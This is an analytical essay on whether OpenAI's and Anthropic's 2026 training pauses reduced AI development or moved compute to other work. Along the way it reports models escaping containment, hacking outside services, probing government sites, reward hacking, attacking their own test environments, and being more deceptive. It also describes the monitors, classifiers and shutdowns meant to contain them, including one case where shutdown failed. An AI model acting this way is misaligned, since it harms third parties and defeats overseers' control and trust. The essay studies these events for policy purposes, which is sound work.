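# Does a voluntary pause on AI training reduce development or move the work elsewhere?

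## What a training pause can stop and what it can leave running

A training pause is an announced, temporary stop to some of the work an AI company does to develop new models. In the summer and autumn of 2026, two of the largest developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, paused parts of their training. OpenAI explained its first pause in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). A pause stops certain jobs but leaves the chips that ran them switched on, so whether development slows depends largely on what those chips are used for next.

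If a company stopped its largest training run, it could free several thousand graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI work. These cost the company nearly as much idle as busy, and other teams have experiments waiting, so the chips might be testing a smaller model the next day. The company would have kept its promise to stop the run, but an outsider could not yet tell whether it was developing AI more slowly or had only changed what it was developing.

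It is realistic to assume that other experiments are waiting for compute, the computing power that trains, tests and runs AI models. Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI budgeted compute every quarter. Researchers could ask for extra "flex" capacity in between, but managers routinely refused it to the team working on long-term safety. These refusals to one team may reflect priorities more than scarcity. But in *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI itself described compute under new safety controls as "valuable and flexible" and predicted that it would go to other research.

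### The work on a company's chips

A language model starts with pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of one) across a very large body of text. In reinforcement learning (RL), which follows, the model attempts tasks and the training software adjusts it according to a score. Most people probably think of these stages when they hear of a training pause, but developers also do a good deal of other research. They test ideas on small models before risking a large run, use existing models to write synthetic data (practice problems, worked answers and conversations for training later models), and evaluate models for skill and safety. They also serve customers, which requires inference (running a model to produce output).

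Coding agents, which are models that write software and run experiments with limited supervision, have become a large workload. OpenAI reported that by mid-August 2026 its median researcher used more than $600 of inference a day, at the prices outside developers pay, and that agents worked 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. A company that pauses only training leaves all of these agents running, including those that help prepare the next training run.

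Companies rarely publish how they divide their chips among these uses. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computing behind AI, estimated from press reports that Anthropic spent about $4.1 billion in 2025 on compute to develop models and $2.7 billion on inference to serve customers. Only part of development compute goes to the final run, which produces the released model. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that final runs took 9.6 percent of OpenAI's research compute spending in 2024, 12.3 percent at the Chinese company Z.ai and 22.6 percent at its competitor MiniMax. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models.

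By contrast, records from three computing clusters suggest that large jobs and pretraining take most of the GPU time. In *SAKURAONE* (2026), Konishi, Tsubouchi and Tsuruta studied an 800-GPU cluster in Japan while a single project used it to build medical language models. Jobs on 136 GPUs or more made up 3.3 percent of all jobs but took 73.3 percent of GPU time. *Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* (2024) reports that pretraining took 69.5 and 94.0 percent of GPU time in the two clusters it covers, while evaluation jobs ran at low priority on spare GPUs.

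Much of the gap comes from what each study counts. Denain and Wu count only runs that ended in a released model, as a share of a whole company's yearly spending. The cluster studies count every large job, released or not, on machines that mainly built models. Timing matters too, because a run that took a tenth of a company's yearly research compute and lasted three months would use about 40 percent of the research chips while it ran. Stopping the largest run can therefore free many chips at once, even where final runs are a small part of yearly spending.

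### Why training is hard to separate from running a model

RL blurs the line most. Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues (2026), in *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, divide one step of RL into four timed phases:

1. The current model writes several attempts at each task in a batch. Engineers call this phase the rollout.
2. A checking program, or another model, scores the attempts.
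3. The training software adjusts the model so that high-scoring attempts become more likely.
4. The software copies the adjusted model to the chips that generate attempts, and the next step begins.

The rollout stage of reinforcement learning is inference. With *B* tasks and *G* attempts at each, the model must generate *B* × *G* answers before each update. A hypothetical batch of 500 tasks, with 16 attempts at each and 10,000 tokens per attempt, would require 80 million tokens for one update.

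Some of this output teaches the model nothing. One common method, group relative policy optimization, rates each attempt against the others at the same task:

advantage = (score − average score of the group) ÷ (standard deviation of the group + a small constant)

If all 16 attempts fail or all succeed, every advantage is zero. The chips have done all the work of generating the attempts, but the training software gets no signal from that task.

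How much of RL is inference depends heavily on the length of the answers. Gholipour and colleagues found that the rollout took 49 percent of the average step's time, and 58 percent when the model reasoned at greater length. The earlier measurements they compile range from roughly 70 percent to over 90. *SortedRL* (2026) reports that the rollout takes 70 percent of computational resources for answers of up to 16,000 tokens. AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go by playing against itself, is an older and more extreme case. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) calculate in *Training Compute Thresholds* that it spent about 54 trillion operations on generating a move and 0.1 trillion on learning from it.

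The chips generate RL attempts with the same inference software that serves customers. Unlike in customer service, the slowest RL attempts can hold up the whole step, and the inference software has to assign each token the same probability as the training software does. Still, a company that stopped only the adjustments to a model could keep most of the activity going. The model could go on attempting the same tasks, the same programs could score it, and the company could call this evaluation. Researchers could save the best attempts for a later run. These would be partly stale for RL, which works best on attempts from the current version of the model, but they could still be used for supervised training, in which a model imitates a fixed set of examples.

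What a pause on training stops depends on how training is defined, and the available definitions disagree. The European Commission (2025), in its guidelines for applying the EU's AI Act, counts the compute used to generate private synthetic data, including data the developer discards. If a developer generates 100 samples and keeps ten, all 100 count. The Commission excludes evaluation and exploratory research that improves models only through what people learn from it. Erben and colleagues propose counting a computation if it directly changes the final model or creates inputs that depend on the model's current state, and they exclude data that other developers could reuse. Generating a private but reusable set of practice problems therefore counts as training under the Commission's rule but not under theirs. Both rules were written to measure a model against a legal threshold. A company that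 used either one to define a pause could keep running most of its small experiments.

### How far a pause reaches

A pause also has a scope, which can be as narrow as one job or as wide as an industry.

| What pauses | What stops | What can go on |
|---|---|---|
| One run | A single job, often the largest | Every other run, including a smaller version of the same one |
| One model class | Work on one family of models | Training and experiments on other families |
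| One training stage | For example, RL on the newest models | Pretraining, data generation, evaluation |
| All research at one company | Its development of models | Customer service there, and research at its competitors |
| Research at several companies | Development at those companies | Development everywhere else |

Companies can combine these, for instance by pausing one training stage for one model class. The narrowest scope is the weakest guide to a company's total effort, because the company's largest training run can shrink while its research grows, even without a pause. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* explains that OpenAI's GPT-5 took less compute in its final run than the earlier GPT-4.5. Meanwhile, OpenAI's research compute spending was on course to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025.

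Proposals for a compulsory pause often set its scope by capability or by quantity of hardware or compute. The essay *AI breakout time* lists several versions: freezing each company at its present level of capability, forbidding progress past a danger threshold, capping the GPUs one organisation may hold, and capping the compute in any one run. These versions differ widely in how they treat the chips that a pause frees up. A company under a per-run cap could use them for several smaller runs, while a cap on total GPUs limits how much work of any kind the company can do.

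Even people who want a pause have not settled which of these they mean. The blog Astral Codex Ten recounted a debate whose participants all considered AI dangerous but could not agree on what "pause" meant. They partly agreed that success would mean governments banning frontier models (those at or near the highest capability of their time) while allowing smaller ones. That would be far stricter than a company's voluntary pause, but it would still leave many of the workloads above untouched.

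Delaying a release is different from pausing training, though news reports often mention the two together. OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model in August 2026 because of the model's hacking abilities, as Axios reported in *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Such a delay keeps the model from customers, but does not by itself prevent researchers from training it further or using it in their own work. It may even leave them more chips, because no customers are using the model yet. During a training pause, by contrast, a company can stop research for weeks and still release its next product on time if that product has already finished training.

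### Reduction, substitution and deferral

Judging whether a pause reduced development requires a baseline, which is the level of activity the company would have reached without the pause. A reduction is a fall in total research compute or research output below that baseline. Substitution is moving chips or staff from the paused work to other development work. Deferral is doing the postponed work after the pause, which delays progress but does not prevent it.

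The substitution ratio puts a number on the movement of chips:

substitution ratio = rise in other development work ÷ fall in the paused work

Suppose a pause frees 100 chips from a training run, and the company's other research grows by 60 chips over the same period. The substitution ratio is 0.6, and the company's total research use has fallen by 40 chips. Those 40 may sit idle or serve customers. The ratio would be 0 if every freed chip left research and 1 if research used as many chips as before.

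The same pause can produce all three outcomes. Suppose it lasts 14 days, and the company then restarts the run and finishes it two weeks late. The run has been deferred. Of the 1,400 chip-days it lost during the pause, 840 went to substitutes, because 60 of its chips moved to other research. The other 40 chips left research, which reduced total research compute by 560 chip-days. That reduction is permanent unless the company makes it up later, for example by moving 40 extra chips from customer service into research for two weeks. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* raises the same question about capabilities, whether a lab that resumes larger runs only returns to its old rate of progress or also catches up with where it would have been.

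The choice of baseline can change the answer a lot. If the company was adding chips anyway, and other research would have grown by 20 without a pause, then only 40 of the 60 chips count as substitution. The ratio drops to 0.4 and the reduction rises to 60. The paused run may also have been close to its end. On the Japanese cluster, jobs that people cancelled accounted for 73.5 percent of GPU time, which Konishi and colleagues attribute largely to researchers ending runs once further training was no longer useful. Medium-sized jobs then became more common as the project moved from pretraining to fine-tuning, the adaptation of a model to specific tasks. An observer who used the early weeks as the baseline could have mistaken this shift for a pause with heavy substitution, although the project never paused.

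The ratio also ignores differences in how chips are used. On that cluster, median GPU utilization was 98.4 percent for large jobs of 17 to 32 machines and 23.4 percent for jobs on a single machine. Sixty chips that move from a large run to small jobs may therefore do far less arithmetic. But those jobs may also answer a question that saves months on the next large run, so estimating research progress from the ratio requires knowing what the sixty chips were doing.

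## How OpenAI's chips were used during its pause of July and August 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and several other services. OpenAI responded with a series of restrictions that began and ended on different dates, which news reports described as a pause. The company first shut off software that its reinforcement learning (RL) runs relied on. Two and a half weeks later, it restricted work on one class of models, Astra. Figures OpenAI released in September suggest that RL fell sharply after the first restriction, while the second mostly moved RL to other models.

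### From July 20 to September 1

Models in RL often attempt programming tasks. Their code must run before a checking program can score it, and it usually runs in containers, which are software environments kept apart from the rest of a machine. On July 20, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI shut down the container service that its training used. It then restored the service with what it called "significant additional restrictions".

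In its August post, OpenAI described this first step more broadly, saying it had stopped frontier models from running in its research clusters wherever a run could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. OpenAI restored a more limited way to run code fairly quickly. Staff then reviewed the workloads one at a time to decide which could safely resume. Some restarted under the new controls, while others needed further changes first.

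OpenAI also paused RL for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. It has dated this pause only as the two weeks after the incident, so if it began on July 20, it ended around August 3. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the pause covered some of the training for Astra, and smaller-scale work then continued under stricter controls. Because the pause applied only to models intended for deployment, a model trained only as an experiment fell outside it and could presumably resume RL once its workflow met the new security rules.

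At the Black Hat security conference in early August, OpenAI staff member Michael Dalton said the company was "consciously slowing down research to enhance security", Axios reported. OpenAI had a second reason to slow down on August 6, when it concluded from tests of Astra that it could not rule out "critical" hacking ability, a level that none of its earlier models had reached. A model at this level can, for example, find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and build working attacks on them without human help.

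OpenAI announced its response the next day, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It paused every internal activity involving Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. Work on Astra could continue in isolated environments with restricted access to networks and tools, where monitors read the model's reasoning and could trigger an interruption.

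The public learned of the two-week RL pause on August 18, after it had ended. OpenAI still had many Astra workloads to move to the more secure environments, and was moving safety and alignment work first. The news site Forkast quoted Mia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research, as saying "We are very far from everything running back to normal." Some lower-risk Astra training had partly resumed by then, but the largest planned RL run remained on hold.

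That run restarted on August 28. If it had been on hold since July 20, the delay was 39 days, much longer than the two weeks in most headlines. On September 1 OpenAI was still holding back some smaller experimental runs.

It is unclear whether the largest run had begun before the hold. In August OpenAI called it a "planned" run, which suggests that it had not, but two weeks later OpenAI wrote that it had "restarted" a run it had previously paused. If the run was already under way, stopping it freed chips; otherwise the hold freed none, and its effect would appear only against a baseline that included the planned run.

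### What kept running

OpenAI continued most of its work during the pause. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, reported that the company continued other research, work on customer products, and smaller-scale training and evaluation. The pause was still the first time OpenAI had paused any part of its AI development over safety. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) compared OpenAI's restrictions with the precautions at its rival Anthropic and concluded that "neither is stopping".

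Researchers also kept using coding agents. OpenAI reported that by mid-August, with much of the Astra work still on hold, a researcher at the 90th percentile of agent use was using more than $7,000 worth of tokens a day at list prices. Every category of research work done by its agents had grown since January, including writing code, giving technical help and monitoring training runs. These comparisons span many months, so they cannot rule out a dip in late July, but they make it hard to believe that research as a whole stopped.

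Some of the freed capacity went to safety work. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported for TIME that the company had shifted resources to it. The Deep View's *OpenAI slows the frontier to regain control* adds that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in the interview that a significant amount of compute and many researchers were moving to alignment research and monitoring. Neither account gives an amount. Such a move would leave total research compute unchanged, because alignment experiments are also research. It could still slow the growth of the models' abilities, and a chip count alone would not show that slowdown.

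The investigation of the incident probably used very little of OpenAI's compute. Experts told Fortune that it had used between $4 million and $15 million worth, according to Forlini. Even the higher estimate is less than one day of OpenAI's projected research compute spending for 2025, which averages roughly $25 million a day. The new monitoring of training runs was a more lasting use of compute, equal to roughly 20 percent of the inference compute it covered.

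The restrictions also took up engineers' time. OpenAI wrote that the new security standards had required substantial engineering work and had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". The company was describing its own sacrifice and gave no figures, but the claim is plausible, because staff who had to rebuild their workflows for a more secure environment had less time for new experiments, however many chips were available.

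### Where the Astra chips went after August 7

The best evidence on substitution comes from the week after OpenAI restricted Astra. OpenAI reported three figures on GPU allocation, meaning the chips assigned to each kind of work, in the RL workloads that it analysed:

- Allocation to Astra-class models fell "a further 59.2 percent", on top of the decline after July 20.
- Allocation to other model classes rose 17.2 percent.
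- The rise offset about 85 percent of the Astra-class fall.

OpenAI gave these as percentages without the numbers of chips behind them. Together, though, they are enough to work out how large a part of the total Astra was. Let *a* be Astra's share of the analysed RL chips just before August 7, so that the other classes held 1 − *a*. The rise in the other classes equals 85 percent of the fall in Astra:

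0.172 × (1 − *a*) = 0.85 × 0.592 × *a*

Solving for *a* gives 0.172 ÷ (0.172 + 0.503), or about 0.255. Astra therefore held roughly a quarter of the analysed RL chips before the restriction. For every 100 chips in use at that point, the change looks like this:

| Model class | Before August 7 | Following week | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra | 25.5 | 10.4 | −15.1 |
| All others | 74.5 | 87.3 | +12.8 |
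| Total | 100.0 | 97.7 | −2.3 |

Total RL allocation fell by only about 2.3 percent, based on an offset of "about 85 percent". The drop would be 3.2 percent if the offset was 80 percent, and 1.4 percent if it was 90 percent. Astra's starting share stays close to a quarter in either case.

The substitution ratio, as defined in the previous section, was about 0.85. That is high, but the restriction could not have reduced RL very much even if the ratio had been zero. Of every 100 chips allocated to RL, Astra had 25 before the restriction and kept about 10, presumably for work that already met the stricter requirements. If the other 15 had sat idle, total RL allocation would have fallen by 15 percent, and research compute as a whole by less, since RL is only part of it.

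### Why July was different from August

After July 20, RL compute fell sharply. OpenAI attributed the decline to the shutdown of the container service and the time teams needed to adapt their workflows to the restored version.

The difference probably arose because switching models did not help in July. A researcher training an Astra model on programming tasks when the container service went down could not have continued with an older model, which would have needed the same service to run its code. RL on tasks that need no code, such as mathematics problems with a known answer, might have continued, but that is a narrower kind of work. After August 7, the researcher could have run the same experiment on an older model, because OpenAI had restored the service and the newest restrictions applied only to Astra.

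OpenAI's July figures show that RL shrank, but not how much of the freed compute stayed in research. Pretraining does not require containers for running model-written code, so chips that left RL could have moved to pretraining, or to small experiments that needed no tools. Idle chips are expensive, so managers had a strong reason to look for such uses. The figures are therefore not enough to conclude that the July shutdown reduced development while the August restriction did not.

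The service shutdown also overlapped with the two-week pause on models intended for deployment, and both would have lowered RL compute. OpenAI attributes the decline mainly to the shutdown and the rebuilding that followed. That seems reasonable, since runs cannot continue without the service whether or not anyone has decided to pause them, but a different mix of the two causes would fit the same decline.

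Despite these doubts, the comparison is useful for designing restrictions. When a restriction covers only one model, researchers can turn to close substitutes, often with the same code and tasks. Restricting something that every RL run needs removes those substitutes, at least until engineers build a replacement.

### How far one week of data can be trusted

The 85 percent figure describes what happened to the chips. It measures the effect of the restriction only if the other model classes' chip use would have stayed level without it. There is good reason to doubt this, because teams had been rebuilding their workflows since July 20. Some runs on other models may have resumed in the week after August 7 because they were ready, regardless of what happened to Astra.

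A little growth of this kind changes the answer considerably. The table below uses the same 100 chips and assumes that Astra's own allocation would have stayed the same without the restriction.

| Growth in other classes without the restriction | Rise due to substitution | Substitution ratio | Reduction in RL chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.8 | 0.85 | 2.3 |
| 5 percent | 9.1 | 0.60 | 6.0 |
| 10 percent | 5.4 | 0.36 | 9.7 |
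| 17.2 percent | 0 | 0 | 15.1 |

The last row is an extreme case and probably wrong, because OpenAI also mentioned anecdotal reports of researchers finding other uses for compute that could no longer go to Astra work. Some substitution clearly took place. But the middle rows are hard to rule out with one week of data, and if one of them is right, the restriction reduced RL by several times as much as the raw total suggests.

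The low starting point also makes "largely unchanged" sound more normal than it was. If RL had dropped to 60 percent of its mid-July level by August 6 (a made-up figure), a further fall of 2.3 percent would bring it to 58.6 percent. RL would be little changed from the previous week but still more than 40 percent below its level before the incident.

The published substitution ratio could be too low because OpenAI analysed only RL workloads, which leaves out most kinds of research. The 2.3 chips that disappeared from the total may have gone to pretraining, data generation or evaluation. If they all did, the ratio for research as a whole would be 1. The published ratio could also be too high because other work was recovering anyway, and the available figures do not show which error is larger.

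Between July 20 and August 6, most of the Astra compute in OpenAI's chart went to runs meant to test the new safety and security measures. Astra used about 25 of every 100 chips in the analysed workloads, so fewer than 13 of every 100 were doing other Astra work. If the mix stayed the same until August 6, the 59.2 percent fall in Astra compute must have included some of the safety tests, because all other Astra work made up less than 50 percent of that compute.

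Those tests may have finished. In that case, their chips would have become free that week even without a restriction, and the 59.2 percent would overstate how much Astra work OpenAI interrupted. The tests may also have had to wait for the more secure environments. OpenAI chose to move safety workloads first, so a long wait is less likely, but some tests could still have stopped for a few days. Tests and development also overlap, since an RL run that checks a safeguard still trains a model.

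The 85 percent figure does not include the largest RL run, which may well have been the most important thing the pause delayed. That run appears to have been on hold both before and after August 7, so it could not contribute to a change between the two weeks. Had it been running on its original schedule, the August baseline would have been higher, perhaps by a lot.

A week is also too short to show how the chips were eventually used. The first substitutes were probably experiments that researchers already had waiting. Some of these would have finished within days, and the freed chips might then have been used less. But large new runs take time to prepare, so substitution could also have grown in the second and third weeks. Meanwhile, Astra work was starting to return to the secure environments. These changes could move the ratio in different directions.

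### The record number of experiments in August

OpenAI reported that the number of experiments per active experimenter reached its highest level in August 2026 since the company began tracking it in January 2025. This shows that researchers still had plenty of experiments they could run under the restrictions. However, the figure has serious gaps as a measure of total research, so it is not strong evidence that research continued at its usual pace.

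Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, described the record as the number of experiments per researcher. But OpenAI counted only people who were running experiments, so the average could rise while the total fell. If 100 people each ran 10 experiments in July, the total would be 1,000. If 20 of them then spent August moving their work to secure environments and the other 80 ran 11 each, the average would reach a new high, but the total would drop to 880. These numbers are hypothetical, but a pause that took some researchers out of the count could produce this pattern.

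The experiments also vary in size. An afternoon's run on eight chips and a month's run on thousands each count as one experiment. The number of experiments can easily rise when a company holds back its largest runs and lets smaller ones continue, as OpenAI was doing in August, at least for its most advanced models. One would expect a record count if researchers had split some of the freed compute into many small jobs.

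The count was already rising before the pause for other reasons. OpenAI linked the long rise to its researchers' growing use of Codex, its coding agent, and noted that its available compute had also grown significantly since 2025. With better tools and more chips every month, records would be common even if a pause was slowing research, and the August count might have been higher without the restrictions.

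The record is evidence against the strong claim that the pause nearly stopped experimental work. It is much weaker evidence on whether OpenAI lost two weeks of progress or none.

### How OpenAI and others interpreted the figures

OpenAI wrote that the week's pattern was "consistent with substitution of some training and experimentation to non-Astra models", which allows for other explanations. It then drew a much broader lesson about compute flowing to other research, and suggested that debates about the pace of AI should also cover how best to use the compute that new controls affect.

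The broader lesson fits August better than July. RL compute fell sharply when new controls began in July, and the published figures do not show where those chips went. OpenAI may know from its own records that it used them for other research, but its published evidence supports a narrower claim, that researchers who lose access to one model will move to another if they can. That finding is still awkward for a company that had told reporters in August that its two-week pause was evidence of "pacing model development". OpenAI published it anyway, which is a reason to take the figures seriously.

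The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* concluded more harshly that the compute had "moved rather than stopped". OpenAI had released the figures on the same day as an essay by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common. The Next Web argued that the figures gave reason to doubt this, because they showed that a safety restriction had achieved little even at a company that wanted it to work.

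That is a fair description of one week of RL, but not of the whole pause, because it leaves out the July decline in RL and the weeks that the largest run lost. It also assumes that a restriction is meant to reduce total compute. The August restriction had the narrower aim of keeping a model with dangerous hacking skills out of environments that could not contain it. Pachocki was concerned about scaling up ever more capable systems faster than anyone can make them safe, but Kahn also quotes him as saying that the strongest argument for training much smarter models quickly is "the need to build defensive systems".

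When the pause became public, Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, argued that pacing means giving companies enough time to meet reasonable safety requirements rather than delaying work for a fixed period, Axios reported. By that standard, moving chips to other models would be acceptable if the work on those models was safe.

OpenAI's own tests give some cause for concern. Other models, not Astra, were responsible for the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI later built a test from the hardest tasks in the evaluation those models had been running, to see whether a model would attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving its task. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier and less capable model, did try this in 56 percent of tests when run without its production safeguards, while Astra never did.

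The test came after weeks of further safety work on Astra, so Astra may have behaved worse in early August. OpenAI had also extended its monitoring to all RL with tools on models at Sol's level or above. But if some of the chips taken off Astra went to models like Sol, the restriction moved compute from a model better at hacking to models more likely to try it.

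## What Anthropic paused in summer 2026 and OpenAI paused in September

OpenAI published percentages for its July and August restrictions. Anthropic gave no compute figures for its pause that summer, and OpenAI gave none for its second pause, in September. Outsiders know about these two pauses only from the companies' descriptions of which work stopped and when. Those descriptions are detailed enough to show that Anthropic's pause was much narrower than some headlines suggested.

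### Anthropic's pause after the July incidents

On July 30, Anthropic reported three incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. An outside evaluator had misconfigured the test environment, which gave the models internet access. Five days later the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported another incident. Its staff had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access for a test, and the model took a series of unauthorised actions online.

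Anthropic described its response on August 31, in Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The company had stopped three kinds of work on unreleased models:

- cybersecurity tests by outside evaluators
- its own cybersecurity tests, "briefly"
- RL in "higher-risk" environments, for several weeks

An RL environment consists of a set of tasks, the software in which the model attempts them, and the rule that scores the result. In *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, Nolan (2026) wrote that Anthropic had "paused training of unreleased models for several weeks". Anthropic's own description covers only the riskier environments and does not mention a halt to pretraining or to RL in ordinary environments.

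Anthropic trains its models on a mix of many environments, so pausing some of them does not necessarily reduce the compute it uses. Suppose that each step of a run uses 500 tasks, and 50 of them come from paused environments. If Anthropic simply removed those tasks, each step would use about 10 percent less compute for generating attempts. If it replaced them with 50 tasks from other environments, the pause would change what the models practised, but the run would use as much compute as before. The substitution ratio would then be 1, even though no chip had moved to a different job. Anthropic has not disclosed whether it removed or replaced the tasks.

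Anthropic has not given exact dates for the pause. It searched its own records in July, prompted by OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face incident, and most of the paused RL had resumed by August 31. The pause almost certainly lasted no more than six weeks for the environments that were running again by then. Customers could use Claude throughout. Employees apparently kept using AI agents too, since Anthropic extended its monitoring to most internal use of them.

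Work resumed in stages as engineers finished new safeguards. For its own tests, Anthropic built a classifier, a program that labels a model's behaviour as it happens. If the classifier detects an attempt to escape or an unexpected internet connection, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Outside evaluators had to commit to new practices before they could resume, including running tests without internet access by default and confirming that each task was solvable, because a model given an impossible task is more likely to look for a way around it.

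Anything that affects the score in RL can change what the model learns, so a monitor that penalised bad behaviour might train the model to hide it. Anthropic wrote that it had adjusted the classifier for RL to avoid this incentive. At the end of August, some high-risk environments still needed human review, and others needed an updated classifier. The speed of the restart therefore depended more on engineers and reviewers than on chips.

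Anthropic alone decided what to stop and when to resume. It planned an independent review of the incidents with METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, but restarted most of the work before the review took place. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, told Nolan that both companies' pauses were "a good first step". He wanted predictable and verifiable limits instead of "ad hoc decisions to slow down".

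### Anthropic's mid-August position

On August 14, about two weeks before it disclosed the pause, Anthropic published a 186-page report on the risks of its models. According to Axios, the company argued that it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the report's safeguards. OpenAI announced its own two-week pause four days later, which made it look as if Anthropic had not paused.

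Anthropic had very likely paused some training by mid-August. The pause lasted several weeks and was mostly over by August 31, so it probably began before August 14. Some of the environments were still paused at the end of the month. Anthropic in mid-August is therefore probably a poor example of a company that had not paused, for instance as a baseline for OpenAI.

Anthropic's two statements do not strictly contradict each other. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) notes that the earlier argument concerned pauses "due to advancing model capabilities", whereas the company paused the environments because of failures in containment and monitoring. A company can consistently believe that its safeguards are sufficient where they exist and stop work where they are missing. But Anthropic admitted on August 31 that its tests had largely relied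 on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. Its assurance two weeks earlier depended on safeguards it was still building for some of its work.

The company was also not forced to pause by a standing rule. Anthropic had once committed to stop training powerful models if their capabilities exceeded its ability to control them, but Axios reported that it withdrew that commitment in February 2026, when it revised its Responsible Scaling Policy.

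### Anthropic's earlier interruptions

Anthropic also slowed some of its research before the July incidents, and these interruptions may have set it back more than the pause did. In early April, its security team began a company-wide effort that took priority over other work, including research where necessary. About 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy, and some researchers temporarily left pretraining or RL to work on safeguards. In September, journalists mentioned the 150 engineers alongside the summer pause, but most teams had met the conditions for returning to their old work by early summer.

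Also in April, Anthropic froze all changes to its production RL environments for about a month because it had been creating environments faster than it could check them. During the freeze, it found problems in more than 10 percent of those in use, including broken tasks and tasks that a model could cheat on. Every repaired environment had to be certified again before it could be used in another training run. The freeze did not require any chips to stop, since training could continue with the environments that already worked, but researchers lost a month of new training material.

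An incident in February shows even more clearly that using compute is not the same as making progress. Anthropic noticed that Mythos Preview, then in reinforcement learning, was reward hacking, or getting high scores without doing the task properly. The model was writing notes to a "reviewer" that the task had never mentioned. It also added too many caveats to its answers to collect a reward intended for honesty. Anthropic discarded three days of training, went back to a saved copy of the model and changed the environments before continuing.

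The chips were busy throughout those three days, so GPU allocation records would show no reduction. But the run lost as much progress as it would have in a three-day pause, and Anthropic also had to pay for the compute. Allocation figures for 2026, if Anthropic published them, would therefore leave out some of the research time it lost to safety problems.

### OpenAI's pause from September 20 to October 1

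On September 20, an internal OpenAI research model was working on a question inside a restricted training environment. It found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that translates website names into network addresses, and used the gap to contact a public chatbot. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* reports that OpenAI's monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and that an employee acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand.

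The safeguards that OpenAI had introduced during its first pause failed here. In August, OpenAI had written that staff should halt an activity if they could not show within 30 minutes that a serious alert was false. If that rule applied, the run continued about two hours too long.

The new pause covered training, evaluation and tool-using inference with OpenAI's most capable models, so OpenAI could not continue tool-using RL attempts by calling them evaluation. It also covered models that OpenAI did not intend to release, unlike the two-week RL pause it disclosed in August.

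Some research could continue during the pause. The strongest models could presumably still write synthetic data without tools, and the pause didn't cover less capable models. It is less clear whether pretraining continued. OpenAI announced a pause on "training", but KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reports that the company later resumed "reinforcement learning training and internal use". That wording suggests that pretraining may have continued throughout, but it is weak evidence.

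The pause did not affect ChatGPT or the service for outside developers, according to 千龙网's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), a report on a Beijing news site. OpenAI held its developer conference on September 29, during the pause. It also had teams of AI agents try to break out of its restricted environments. The agents found several previously unknown flaws, including one in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Attacking a test environment requires tools, so if the agents ran on OpenAI's strongest models, the company must have made an exception for this work.

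OpenAI dates the pause from September 20 to October 1, or eleven days. The public learned of it on September 25. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*, an Associated Press story, dates the decision to that day, hours after OpenAI disclosed several other incidents, which would make the pause six days long. OpenAI may have stopped the one run on September 20 and the rest of the work later that week, which would explain both versions.

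OpenAI resumed training on October 1 but did not announce the restart until October 23. For those three weeks, an outsider could reasonably have thought the company was still paused.

OpenAI's own condition for restarting was that it be "confident that we have additional safeguards". In practice this meant checking its repairs, completing the break-out tests and cutting frontier training off from the internet. Three days before the restart, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that companies should need structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier RL run. OpenAI called the full version of this "an aspirational north star", so it was probably not a firm requirement for the October restart.

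OpenAI has released no GPU allocation figures for these eleven days, so we can't judge how much substitution occurred during this pause. The 85 percent offset from August is a poor stand-in because it came from a restriction on a single model class, when researchers could move their experiments to other models. In September they may have also lost their best coding agents, which would have slowed work on the other models. But after two months of restrictions, they may have become quicker at switching. The September offset could therefore have been higher or lower than August's.

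A more certain loss came from OpenAI's decision not to resume the run in which the escape happened. The company planned a new run with additional alignment measures, which means spending compute again on training it had already done. This hardly matters if the abandoned run was two days old, but if it was two months old, the loss was far greater than that from the pause itself.

### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

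During the September pause, OpenAI also withheld a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra. On September 28, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* that the company had dropped its plan to release the model in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said it had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. According to The Wall Street Journal, it was more deceptive and had more trouble keeping to the tasks users had authorised.

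This is weaker evidence of slower development than a stopped training run, because training had already finished. As with the delayed release of Astra in August, researchers could keep using the model, for instance to produce data for its successor.

Still, OpenAI had used compute on a product it could not sell, and fixing the alignment problems may have required more training than it had planned. The company has since written that its stricter requirements are slowing releases. But the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *AI #195* that GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November, so customers waited only a month or two longer for a new model. That short delay does not show whether research slowed down.

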